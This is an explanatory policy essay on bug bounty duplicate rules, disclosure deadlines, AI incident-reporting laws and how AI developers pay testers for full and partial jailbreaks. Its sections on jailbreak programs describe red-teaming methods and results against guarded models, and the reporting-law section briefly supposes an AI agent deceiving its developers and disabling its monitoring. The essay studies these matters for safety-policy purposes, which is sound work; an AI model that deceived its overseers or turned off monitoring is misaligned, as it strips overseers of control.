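Until April 2020, Mozilla paid only the first outsider to report a flaw. Bug hunters who ran automated tests on Firefox Nightly could miss the reward by a few hours, because they were all testing the same new code. Mozilla announced in *Firefox’s Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) that it would split the reward among everyone who reported the flaw within 72 hours of the first report.

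Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* has since shortened the window to 48 hours. If the reports differ in quality, the reporters split the amount the weaker report would have earned, and the author of the better one gets an additional amount. For example, if one report deserved $2,000 and the other $3,000, each reporter would get $1,000 before that addition.

Splitting the bounty makes a short delay cheaper. Suppose a hunter has a finished bug worth $3,000, and a rival has a 10% chance of reporting it in any two-day period. If only the first reporter gets paid, waiting two days costs her $300 on average. With a 48-hour split and reports of equal quality, it costs her about $135. She can use the time to write a better report, and Mozilla receives it only two days later. But the split makes little difference to a hunter considering waiting six weeks for a chain, because a rival who reports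 first will probably do so more than two days before her.

In *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020), Mozilla reserved the first four days after a flaw entered the code for its internal testing. By April 2024, it had extended this period to seven days, and it paid hunters nothing for a flaw they reported if its own testing also caught it in that time.

In March 2026, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* reported a recent increase in duplicates and said that some researchers had managed to race its internal tools. The current seven-day reservation also covers older flaws that a new detection method has just made easier to find. A hunter can therefore no longer secure a reward by reporting a flaw a few hours before Mozilla's own tools find it, but she still has a reason to report before other hunters do.

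### AI tools and the first-finder rule

Mozilla did not attribute the extra duplicates to AI, but they came at about the same time as a surge in AI-assisted findings elsewhere. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports that submissions to the Zero Day Initiative rose by 450% and that a single Firefox flaw eliminated competing contest entries. Google responded to the surge in its own bounty programs by cutting some Chrome rewards and freezing part of its open-source bounty.

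AI-written reports cause two problems for a first-finder rule. Many are invalid, and staff have to read them to find the valid ones. If this delays fixes, honest hunters will submit more duplicates in the meantime. Other reports are valid but describe flaws that several people's tools found at almost the same time, so the reward goes to whoever submits fastest rather than whoever did the most original work.

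Mozilla now requires a reproducible test mainly to address the first of these problems, reports that waste its staff's time. The requirement also means that a hunter with a promising but unproven finding can't earn a reward until she has built the test. A strict standard of evidence could delay reports of partial AI findings in the same way. If a developer required a jailbreak to work on, say, 40 out of 50 questions before it would look at a report, it would receive fewer poor reports, but testers would have to work longer on the good ones before submitting them.

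Companies could also discourage duplicates by penalizing people who submit them. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a modeling paper in *Management Science*, suggests that this can backfire. It finds that policies that are better at reducing duplicate reports can leave the company worse off. In the model, a company and a group of hackers search for the same flaw, and a hacker who finds it can either report it for a reward or misuse it. Each party's chance of finding the flaw first is its effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a constant for how hard the flaw is to find. The model's main point is that a bounty turns some potential attackers into helpers.

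This could happen if the penalty makes reporting less attractive than misuse. Suppose a hacker could earn $10,000 by reporting a flaw or $9,700 by misusing it, but there is a 20% chance that someone has already reported it and the company has fixed it, in which case he earns nothing either way. Reporting is worth $8,000 on average and misuse $7,760, so he reports. If the company charges $1,500 for a duplicate report, reporting is worth only $7,700, and he does better by misusing the flaw. These figures are invented, and most hunters would presumably not consider a crime for an extra $60. The example also leaves out people who keep a flaw while they work on a bigger one. Still, it is a reason to be careful about punishing duplicates, especially when finders can't tell whether a flaw has already been reported.

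The effect of AI tools on withholding is harder to predict. If rivals with AI tools found Ada's small flaw 5.5 times as often, in line with the 450% increase in submissions, a 10% risk of being overtaken in six weeks would become 44%. That is still too low to make her report at once, but a 25% risk would become 79%, which is high enough. These figures probably overstate the change, because some of the extra submissions are invalid and many concern other flaws.

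Ada can use the same tools. If they raise her chance of completing the chain from 30% to 60%, her threshold for reporting at once rises from 73% to 84%. She may also learn much sooner whether a chain exists. If an AI agent can settle that question in two days, she has little reason to hold the small flaw for six weeks, and the webmail company would hear about it more than a month earlier with no change to the reward.

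## Disclosure deadlines in software and reporting deadlines for AI developers

Once Ada reports her small flaw, the webmail company decides how quickly to fix it. Finders set disclosure deadlines to speed up this fix. If the company misses the deadline, attackers learn about the flaw while customers are still exposed.

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped the two-week extensions and the 30 extra days after a fix from its 90-day disclosure rule. It will now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. A few exceptions apply, including for flaws that attackers are already using.

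AI prompted the change. More people now find the same flaws, and attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding details after a fix protects few users. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can't keep up with negotiations over whether each one counts as fixed.

### Why software makers delay

A company saves money by delaying a fix, and it would often prefer that nobody published the flaw. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) describes companies that ignore outsiders' reports, give them low priority or leave the fix for the next version of the product. Some bug bounties forbid hunters to publish as a condition of taking part, so the company is paying for control over publication as well as for the report.

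*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a company that chooses when to release a fix and a public body that chooses how long to wait before publishing the vulnerability. The company typically releases the fix later than would be best for society, because it doesn't bear all the harm to users. The public body can get the fix released sooner by shortening the wait, and a longer wait doesn't always produce a better fix.

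As an invented example, suppose that fixing a flaw in *t* weeks costs a company $360,000 divided by *t*, so faster fixes cost more. Each week the flaw stays open costs users $30,000 and the company $10,000. The company's own costs are lowest if it takes six weeks, but the combined cost to the company and its users is lowest at three. A three-week deadline gets the flaw fixed in three weeks only if publication would cost the company at least another $30,000 for each week the fix is late.

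That condition could easily fail for a jailbreak. Many people already assume that determined users can get past a chatbot's safeguards, so one more published example may do the developer little harm.

### What happened to patching times

Arora and Telang, with Krishnan and Yang, also tested whether publishing a flaw speeds up its fix. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, they estimate that a software maker is nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw is public. If that chance stayed constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40.

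A re-analysis of their data makes the result look less secure. Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), which covers flaws from 2001 to 2003, found that makers fixed privately disclosed flaws sooner. One possible explanation is that finders kept the most serious flaws private and makers fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, the post concludes that private disclosure makes fixes take 35% longer, which would agree with the original study.

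However, this appears to misread the regression, which estimates the rate at which fixes arrive, so the positive result for private disclosure means faster fixes. The result also varies by year. At average severity, the post's coefficients imply that makers fixed private flaws at 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, but at only 0.7 times the rate in 2003. The model is too unstable and fits the data too poorly to overturn the original study, but it shows how much the result depends on the adjustments. Both analyses also measure the effect of publication, whereas a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication.

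The main evidence on deadlines is Project Zero's own record. By July 2025, the team had 2,131 reports under the 90-day rule and had published 95 of them without a fix, so Project Zero puts the share fixed under deadline at 95.5%. That figure includes fixes made during extensions. From February 2015, when extensions became available, software makers fixed 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% in the next two weeks. One maker responded 40% faster than it had seven years earlier, and another doubled how often it released security updates. The record has no comparison group, so makers may have improved for other reasons.

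Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists each of the team's reports. By November 3, 2026, vendors had closed 57 of that year's reports, nearly always with a fix, in a median of 42 days.

| Days since the report | Reports closed by then | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| **30** | 19 | 33% |
| **60** | 36 | 63% |
| **90** | 54 | 95% |

At these speeds, makers would miss most 30-day deadlines. The table also makes them look faster than they were, because it leaves out flaws that were still open. Of the 46 reports whose 90-day deadline had passed, makers had closed 37 (80%) in time. Six were still open, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

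The list exists because the team decided in 2025 to announce early that it has reported a flaw. Willis hoped this would help companies that build products from other companies' parts. A phone maker, for example, may not know that a chip supplier has a fix it should be passing on to customers. It is hard to tell whether the announcements have helped, because the date a fix first reached a user's device is unknown for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

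Like bounty records, these figures begin with the report. They measure the maker's delay, not the finder's, which a deadline does nothing to shorten.

A short deadline might discourage early reports of partial findings. Suppose Ada joins a team that publishes every report after 30 days, and she expects to spend six weeks looking for the rest of her chain. If she reports the first piece now, her rivals could read it before she finishes. Under a 90-day rule, she would finish almost seven weeks before publication.

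### Whether publication helps attackers

Project Zero's older defense of publishing unfixed flaws was that attackers gain little from it. A report usually describes only one part of an exploit chain, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw to use. Vendors also tend to release a fix soon after missing a deadline.

AI tools weaken the first part of that defense, because they make it easier to turn a report into an attack. They also make it more likely that attackers already know about the flaw. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in holding off publication, so the team is shortening its deadline gradually. Makers had warned that a sudden change would expose users. They also said it could lead companies to fix the flaws Project Zero reports ahead of more serious ones, or to give up on deadlines they could not meet.

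Studies from before current AI tools suggest that publication mainly affects when attacks happen. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws disclosed in full with those disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more of the potential targets, but it didn't change the total volume of attacks. The effect was larger when many flaws were disclosed at once, which is a reason for caution now that AI tools are finding so many.

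Releasing a fix can also alert attackers to a flaw, even if the maker releases it quietly. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that releasing a fix for a secret flaw set off a spike in attacks, while fixing an already public flaw reduced them.

### An AI developer that sets deadlines for others

Anthropic's models find flaws in other people's software, and the company sets disclosure deadlines for the makers. In January 2027, the deadline for serious flaws will fall from 90 days to 30, and the deadline for all others will fall to 45. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the reasons include the risk that someone else finds the same flaw and AI models' new ability to help write fixes.

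Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is more flexible in its details than Project Zero's policy. A maker that is making progress may get 14 more days. Anthropic also generally accepts the maker's severity rating, so a maker can gain 15 days by rating a serious flaw as moderate. Project Zero ignores severity when setting deadlines, reasoning that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

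In November 2026, Anthropic said it had not yet published some serious flaws that were past its 90-day deadline, and it gave the software makers another 30 days. Deadlines put less pressure on makers who have seen earlier ones pass without consequences.

Under the policy, a finder can also cause delay for reasons unrelated to a prize. A human researcher normally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, and the company agrees on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. A confirmed flaw could therefore wait in a queue before its deadline starts. Anthropic aims to notify makers as soon as possible but sets no maximum for this wait.

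### What could replace publication for AI findings

Publishing a jailbreak can be more harmful than publishing a software flaw, because an attacker may have no work left to do. If the scene with the retiring magician got a model to explain something dangerous, anyone could copy the scene from the finder's website. A partial jailbreak is somewhat closer to Project Zero's single link in a chain, although other people could use it to find the rest of the jailbreak.

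In one way, a short deadline suits jailbreaks better than it suits software. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, without waiting for users to install an update. But blocking one prompt, such as the magician scene, may not block another that exploits the same weakness, such as a letter to a grandchild, so the finder and the developer may disagree about whether the problem is fixed. Project Zero's new rule avoids this dispute because it applies regardless of the state of the fix. Such a rule is harder to justify when the published prompt might still work. If the developer has released the model for download, it can't change the copies that people already have.

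Disclosure deadlines are even harder to set for dangerous-capability findings, because there is no patch to wait for and publishing a demonstration could teach people how to use the capability.

A finder could keep the deadline but publish only the fact that a problem exists when it expires. For example, the finder might announce that a developer has received a universal jailbreak and, 30 days later, whether it still works, without ever releasing the prompt. Willis argues that such a notice doesn't materially help attackers find a software flaw. A notice about a jailbreak could help them more if it names the topic or technique, and it would do little to embarrass a developer whose customers already expect jailbreaks.

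The finder could also pass the details privately to someone else. Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator if a software maker doesn't reply within 15 days. For a jailbreak, the recipient could be a government testing body or competing developers whose models might have the same weakness. But Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen this cause leaks and delay fixes. Neither substitute has a track record like Project Zero's.

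Another of Project Zero's rules might transfer more easily to AI. If a software maker says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. The team says this has made companies assess its reports more carefully. An AI developer that dismissed a jailbreak as harmless would have little reason to object if the finder then published it.

### What the law requires AI developers to report

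Unlike a disclosure deadline, a reporting deadline requires the developer to tell an authority, and no one threatens to publish. The table shows the deadlines as of December 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025; companies choose whether to sign the code |
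| **What triggers a report** | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models |
| **Who receives it** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Time limit** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
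| **Partial results and near misses** | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded |
| **What competitors see** | Anonymized annual summaries | Annual reports | Nothing directly |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says California's reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts if it leads to death or injury. An outsider's report of a universal jailbreak would not meet any of these tests unless someone had already used the jailbreak to do serious harm.

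New York's list is similar. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article, describes one item that doesn't require an injury: developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. California's statute has an equivalent item. This could cover a near miss, such as an AI agent that disables its monitoring during ordinary work before staff stop it. But the rule applies only outside evaluations, so the same behavior wouldn't count in a test designed to provoke it. The exclusion avoids penalizing developers for testing, but it also leaves out many of the early warnings that tests are meant to produce.

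California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so it can put pressure on a developer that learns of one before anyone else does. New York's limit is much shorter, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it a marked departure from California's. But most findings fall outside both deadlines.

California has another route that fits unfinished work better. Large developers must report to the state every three months on their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The state receives confidential summaries of these assessments, and an early sign of a dangerous capability could appear in one before the model's release. But the finding might wait nearly three months, or the summary might leave it out.

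Competitors learn little from the incident reports that AI developers file with California. The state can share the reports with its legislature, its governor and the federal government, but everyone else gets anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A rival whose model shares a reported weakness could wait many months for a summary that may be too general to act on.

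In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. A breach can qualify as a serious incident before anyone is hurt, but a worrying test result does not. Signatories instead describe test results in a report they give the AI Office around the time they release a model. The Act's confidentiality rules keep both kinds of report from competitors.

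### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

A June 2024 proposal, Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, would require or encourage much earlier reports of capabilities that could help people cause serious harm or defend against it. Developers, outside testers, whistleblowers and members of the public would send evidence of such capabilities to a US government office acting as a clearinghouse, which would pass important reports to "defenders" who can act on them.

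The defenders would belong to working groups for each type of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Government agencies would lead the groups, but private companies, including other AI developers, could join. Unlike the three laws, the proposal gives competitors a way to see a finding while it is still useful.

In one of its examples, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the clearinghouse, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency checks the result while the developer tightens security around the model. They then use the model to find flaws so that infrastructure operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and finds few flaws left to exploit.

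The comparison with software disclosure works well here because the defenders have something to fix, even though nobody can patch the capability. There might be fewer quick remedies for a finding about biological weapons. The example also assumes that no competitor or adversary reaches the same capability first.

The proposal estimates that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or roughly $8,000 to $80,000 per report. It recommends mandatory reporting with time limits and cites existing cybersecurity rules that set limits of 72 hours and one hour, but it doesn't choose a limit for AI. On partial results, several experts consulted for the proposal warned that small gains in capability could add up to a serious risk without any single gain triggering an alarm.

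Little of the federal plan has been carried out. Congress has not created the clearinghouse, and President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order whose reporting duties the proposal was meant to strengthen. California and New York now have offices that receive incident reports, including from members of the public. The Frontier Model Forum's members separately share findings with one another. No office receives early capability findings and promptly sends them to both government defenders and rival developers.

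### The Forum's objections

The Frontier Model Forum is wary of short deadlines and broad duties to report. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) warns that some time limits are set as if a company had already found the cause of an incident or assessed its full impact. These limits would lead to premature, unreliable reports or place an unrealistic burden on companies.

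This objection to the existing laws is weaker than it may sound. According to Counsel Stack, California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI gives the same list for New York. A company can usually supply a date and a description within 72 hours without knowing the cause, but deciding whether a model's deception increased catastrophic risk could take longer. The EU's code allows for this with a brief initial report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

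The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing arrangement exposes them to reporting duties. Suppose Acorn tells Birch about a jailbreak, and Birch searches its records and discovers that someone has used it to cause a death. Birch must now report the incident within days and may face a lawsuit. It might have preferred not to hear from Acorn, even though the warning left its users better off.

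That doesn't make every duty to report self-defeating. Birch could have found the incident in its own records, and Acorn's warning creates a duty only if there is an incident to find. The concern would be much stronger if a law required reports of every shared jailbreak or early capability result. The 2024 proposal would protect companies from liability for what they report, which is meant to reduce the concern. The Forum's members would have to comply with these duties, so they have their own reasons to prefer narrow ones.

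The Forum recommends voluntary sharing of near misses and other early warnings, partly so that authorities don't receive more reports than they can use. Voluntary sharing may well encourage developers to be franker about unfinished findings. But the Forum proposes no time limit for it, so developers could still decide how long to keep an early warning to themselves.

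## How AI developers pay outsiders for full and partial jailbreaks

An outsider who finds a jailbreak usually can't claim an ordinary bug bounty for it. When OpenAI's security bounty paid at most $20,000, the company asked bug hunters not to submit model safety problems because such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second public bounty for safety problems, such as AI agents that take harmful actions, but it excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's security bounty also excludes them.

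Both companies pay for jailbreaks through separate programs, mainly concerned with biology, that testers must apply to join. The programs differ considerably in how they treat testers who find only a partial jailbreak.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

The first round, announced in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI set ten questions about biology and chemistry that the model should refuse to answer. It offered $25,000 to the first tester to get answers to all ten with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. It might also pay smaller amounts for "partial wins" at its discretion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that September.

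In the conjuring example, OpenAI would have decided how much to pay for a scene that worked on eight of the ten tricks. A team with three scenes that together worked on all ten would have earned $10,000 if no other team had done this first.

In April 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize, according to its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). The first winner to use a single prompt would still receive $25,000, but a team that used several prompts would now be paid only at OpenAI's discretion.

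On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. The announcement offers this for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer specifies the first one. OpenAI may therefore pay several testers, but it doesn't promise to. Participants may receive more detailed rules. The program covers OpenAI's frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward, so newer models should come into scope. However, OpenAI announces scope changes to participants, so outsiders can't tell which model is the current target.

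If OpenAI has dropped the first-finder rule, testers with a finished jailbreak have less reason to hurry. Suppose a tester has one worth $50,000, and a rival has a 10% chance of reporting the same one in any week. Under a first-finder rule, waiting a week costs her $5,000 on average. If OpenAI pays everyone, she loses the reward only if the rival's report leads OpenAI to fix the weakness before she submits. But a continuing program gives testers no reason to save a jailbreak for the next round, the way bug hunters saved bugs for Google's annual Pwnium contest.

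The increase also applied to GPT-5.5, so a tester who had a finished GPT-5.5 jailbreak in June gained $25,000 by waiting until July to report it. Testers may now expect another increase.

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and made up the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. Under these terms, a hunter who expects an increase within a few weeks loses little by reporting now rather than waiting. The July announcement for the biology bounty contains no such promise.

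### Anthropic's sliding scale

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first large private round. The company invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful requests and answers. About 183 took an active part. Anthropic gave them ten questions and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many the jailbreak answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

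Nobody got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak, but Anthropic still paid $95,000. Almost $3,000 of that was for surveys, so about $92,000 went to partial results. Of the 113 reports, Anthropic set aside 28 as invalid, off-topic or replaced by a later version. It paid an average of a little over $1,000 for each of the other 85.

This is good evidence that testers will submit partial jailbreaks to a developer that pays for them. It is weaker evidence about how soon they will submit them, because Anthropic had no comparison group that it paid only for complete jailbreaks. The rules could also have either sped up or delayed reports. For most of the round, a tester who submitted a report learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once. The feedback was a reason to report early, but with only one retry, a tester might have waited until the work was nearly finished.

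Anthropic later widened the gap between its rewards for partial and full jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes tests of several newer safeguards, with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Partway through, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. It also added 5% for each especially detailed answer. Anthropic wanted to encourage people to look for universal jailbreaks, but the wider gap also gives them more reason to hold back partial ones.

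The company has a serious argument for a steep pay scale. Sharma and colleagues consider a harmful project with many steps, each of which requires the model's help. If a jailbreak gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, the chance of getting ten in a row is only 0.6%. A jailbreak that works on nearly everything is therefore far more dangerous than one that works on a bit more than half of requests. Paying according to danger leads to a steep scale, but this conflicts with the aim of getting early reports, for which a developer should pay according to difficulty.

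However, attackers can combine partial jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues pooled each tester's reports to check this. When they required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best single report answered five questions, and the best tester's pooled reports answered six. Pooling across testers could add more, since different people may get past the safeguards on different questions. A developer that hears about partial jailbreaks early can fix them before someone combines them.

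Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the eight questions, so some partial jailbreaks qualify. Testers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in the oldest safeguard, and only four answered all eight questions. A bounty that paid only for complete jailbreaks would have paid nothing for the other nine.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, said he was disappointed Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His complaint applies more to how Anthropic defined success than to how it paid, since all the jailbreak money in that round went to partial results.

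Anthropic currently pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are. Two testers with different jailbreaks can both be paid, and a tester whose jailbreak produces vaguer answers earns less rather than nothing. The published terms don't specify a payment for a jailbreak that works on only a few questions.

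The word "novel" probably preserves part of the first-finder rule, because Anthropic can decide that a second tester's similar jailbreak isn't new. The company's ordinary security bounty is stricter and clearer. Under rules updated in May 2026, Anthropic pays only for the first report it receives of a given flaw, and only if its staff can fully reproduce the problem. Several flaws with the same underlying cause earn a single bounty.

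Anthropic has also opened a program for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. It says developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and it has proposed a scale for rating severity. If they agreed on a scale, a developer could publish a price for each level, and testers would know in advance how much a partial jailbreak would pay.

Dangerous-capability findings don't fit any of these programs well. The jailbreak bounties pay people for getting past safeguards, so someone who discovers that a model is unexpectedly good at planning cyberattacks has no published reward to claim. OpenAI considers unlisted problems case by case under its public safety bounty, but it looks for problems that can be fixed with discrete steps, and a dangerous capability seldom can be.

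### The 2025 public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal, and the other two used jailbreaks that weren't universal.

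Two of the four won the announced prizes. Anthropic then decided to pay the other two as well, bringing the total to $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts four winning teams.

The extra $25,000 went to people who would have received nothing under a strict first-finder rule. If future entrants expect similar payments, they will worry less about coming second and have less reason to hurry.

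Anthropic's chart of the challenge shows that 339 people passed the first level and four passed the last. The other 335 therefore had a jailbreak that worked on at least one question, and none of them received a prize. Some participants started before any prize was offered. This shows that people will work on jailbreaks even when partial success is unpaid, at least for a week and with a public scoreboard of levels.

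The challenge doesn't show whether participants would have reported their partial results, because they had no need to. It ran on Anthropic's servers and an automated grader judged the answers, so Anthropic had a record of each person's progress even without a report. The late successes are also hard to interpret, because the prize may have drawn in better testers or made existing ones try harder, or people may have needed five days to learn how the safeguards worked.

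Testers work on the developer's servers, so the developer may also spot a partial jailbreak that nobody has reported. Anthropic says one aim of its current program is to test its ability to do this.

The developer could also use its logs to measure withholding directly. Participants in Anthropic's first private round had to submit the IDs of the messages in which their jailbreak worked. Anthropic could compare the date of the first such message with the date of the report. This would miss a tester who developed the jailbreak on another company's model first, but it would still be much better evidence than bug bounty records.

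### How much a partial jailbreak would have to pay

The step-by-step race gives a rough price for a partial result. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes two equally hard steps, first finding a prompt that works on some questions and then extending it to all of them. The reward for the first step must be at least the reward for the second multiplied by the strongest entrant's share of the entrants' combined ability.

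If the reward for the second step is $50,000, the reward for the first must be $25,000 with two equally able entrants, but only $5,000 with ten. The table also covers cases where one step takes longer than the other.

| | Two entrants | Ten entrants |
|---|---|---|
| **Both steps equally hard** | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| **First step takes twice as long** | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| **Second step takes twice as long** | $12,500 | $2,500 |

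The number of entrants matters less if one of them is much better than the rest. A single expert with half the total ability would still need to be paid $25,000 for the first of two equally hard steps, however many beginners joined. The developer also pays more when there are more steps. If a universal jailbreak took five equally hard steps, the developer would have to pay $25,000 for each of the first four if there were two equal entrants, or $5,000 for each if there were ten.

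These figures assume that the developer pays the $50,000 on top of the payment for the first step. If it instead deducted that payment from a total of $50,000, a first payment of about $16,700 would be enough with two entrants, and about $4,500 with ten.

OpenAI's 2025 terms came fairly close to this structure. If the first step is clearing all ten questions with several prompts and the second is clearing them with one, the first paid 40% as much as the second. That would be enough with three or more equally able entrants, provided the steps were equally hard and a team could collect both prizes. Since April 2026, OpenAI has published no fixed amount for the first step, so a tester can't tell whether a partial jailbreak will earn $5,000 or $500.

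However, these prices are probably too high for a private program, where a report doesn't help rivals catch up. Suppose Ada has a prompt that would earn $2,000 now and a 20% chance of turning it into a $50,000 universal jailbreak within a month. If she waits and nobody else reports first, she earns $11,600 on average. If she reports now and the developer lets her claim the remaining $48,000 later, she earns the same average without the risk that someone else reports the first prompt. She should therefore report immediately, even though $2,000 is far below the amounts in the table.

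This depends on the developer leaving the weakness open for her. If there is a 50% chance that a fix would stop her from finishing, reporting now is worth only $6,800, so she waits unless the chance of being overtaken is above 41%. At 10%, the developer would have to pay about $22,000 for the partial jailbreak to get her to report it immediately. Private reporting therefore makes early reports cheap only if the tester can still pursue her target after reporting.

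Anthropic kept its safeguards unchanged throughout the public challenge, so one participant's progress could not make later levels harder. In its continuing program, testers attack Anthropic's most advanced model and its current classifiers, either of which can change before they finish. Letting testers finish on the older version would avoid this, and would probably cost less than paying $22,000 for each promising partial jailbreak.

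### What testers agree not to reveal

Both companies require testers to sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's testers may reveal that the program exists and that they take part in it. Without express permission, they may not reveal

- any jailbreak outside the program, even one that Anthropic has fixed;
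- the test questions;
- details of the classifiers and other safeguards;
- information about the models they test;
- the identity of other participants.

A tester who signs this agreement can't set a disclosure deadline, because publishing requires Anthropic's consent even after a fix. Anthropic therefore decides how quickly to act without the deadline pressure that software makers face. A tester who wants to publish without that consent has to work outside the program and give up the reward.

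Anthropic's list also prevents a tester from warning another developer whose model may have the same weakness. OpenAI's agreement covers findings, so it presumably does too. But for the less dangerous findings in its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic says researchers are free to report similar flaws to other organizations and that it will never try to stop them.

A tester in both programs might try the same prompt on both companies' models and report each success separately. It's unclear whether the agreements allow this, because the second report would reveal a jailbreak that works on the first company's model. A cautious tester would ask permission, which would delay the second report. She might also check the other model before reporting to anyone, since the two companies could pay up to $85,000 in total. The confidentiality terms would then delay the first report too.

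The developers say little about why they require secrecy. Anthropic says only that the agreement protects the program's confidentiality, and OpenAI's announcements give no reason. Secrecy can still prevent misuse. Anyone can copy a working prompt, the test questions point to information that the developer considers dangerous, and details of the safeguards could help people get past them. These reasons are strong for a jailbreak that still works, but weaker for one that the developer has fixed, unless a small change would make it work again. They are even weaker as reasons not to tell another developer privately.

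Anthropic may indefinitely use, store, share or publish anything testers submit. It can therefore warn a competitor about a jailbreak when the person who found it can't, but the warning depends on Anthropic's willingness to share.

Secrecy also leaves outsiders with little way to judge claims about jailbreaks. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders couldn't check by running its private test questions with the researcher's prompt.

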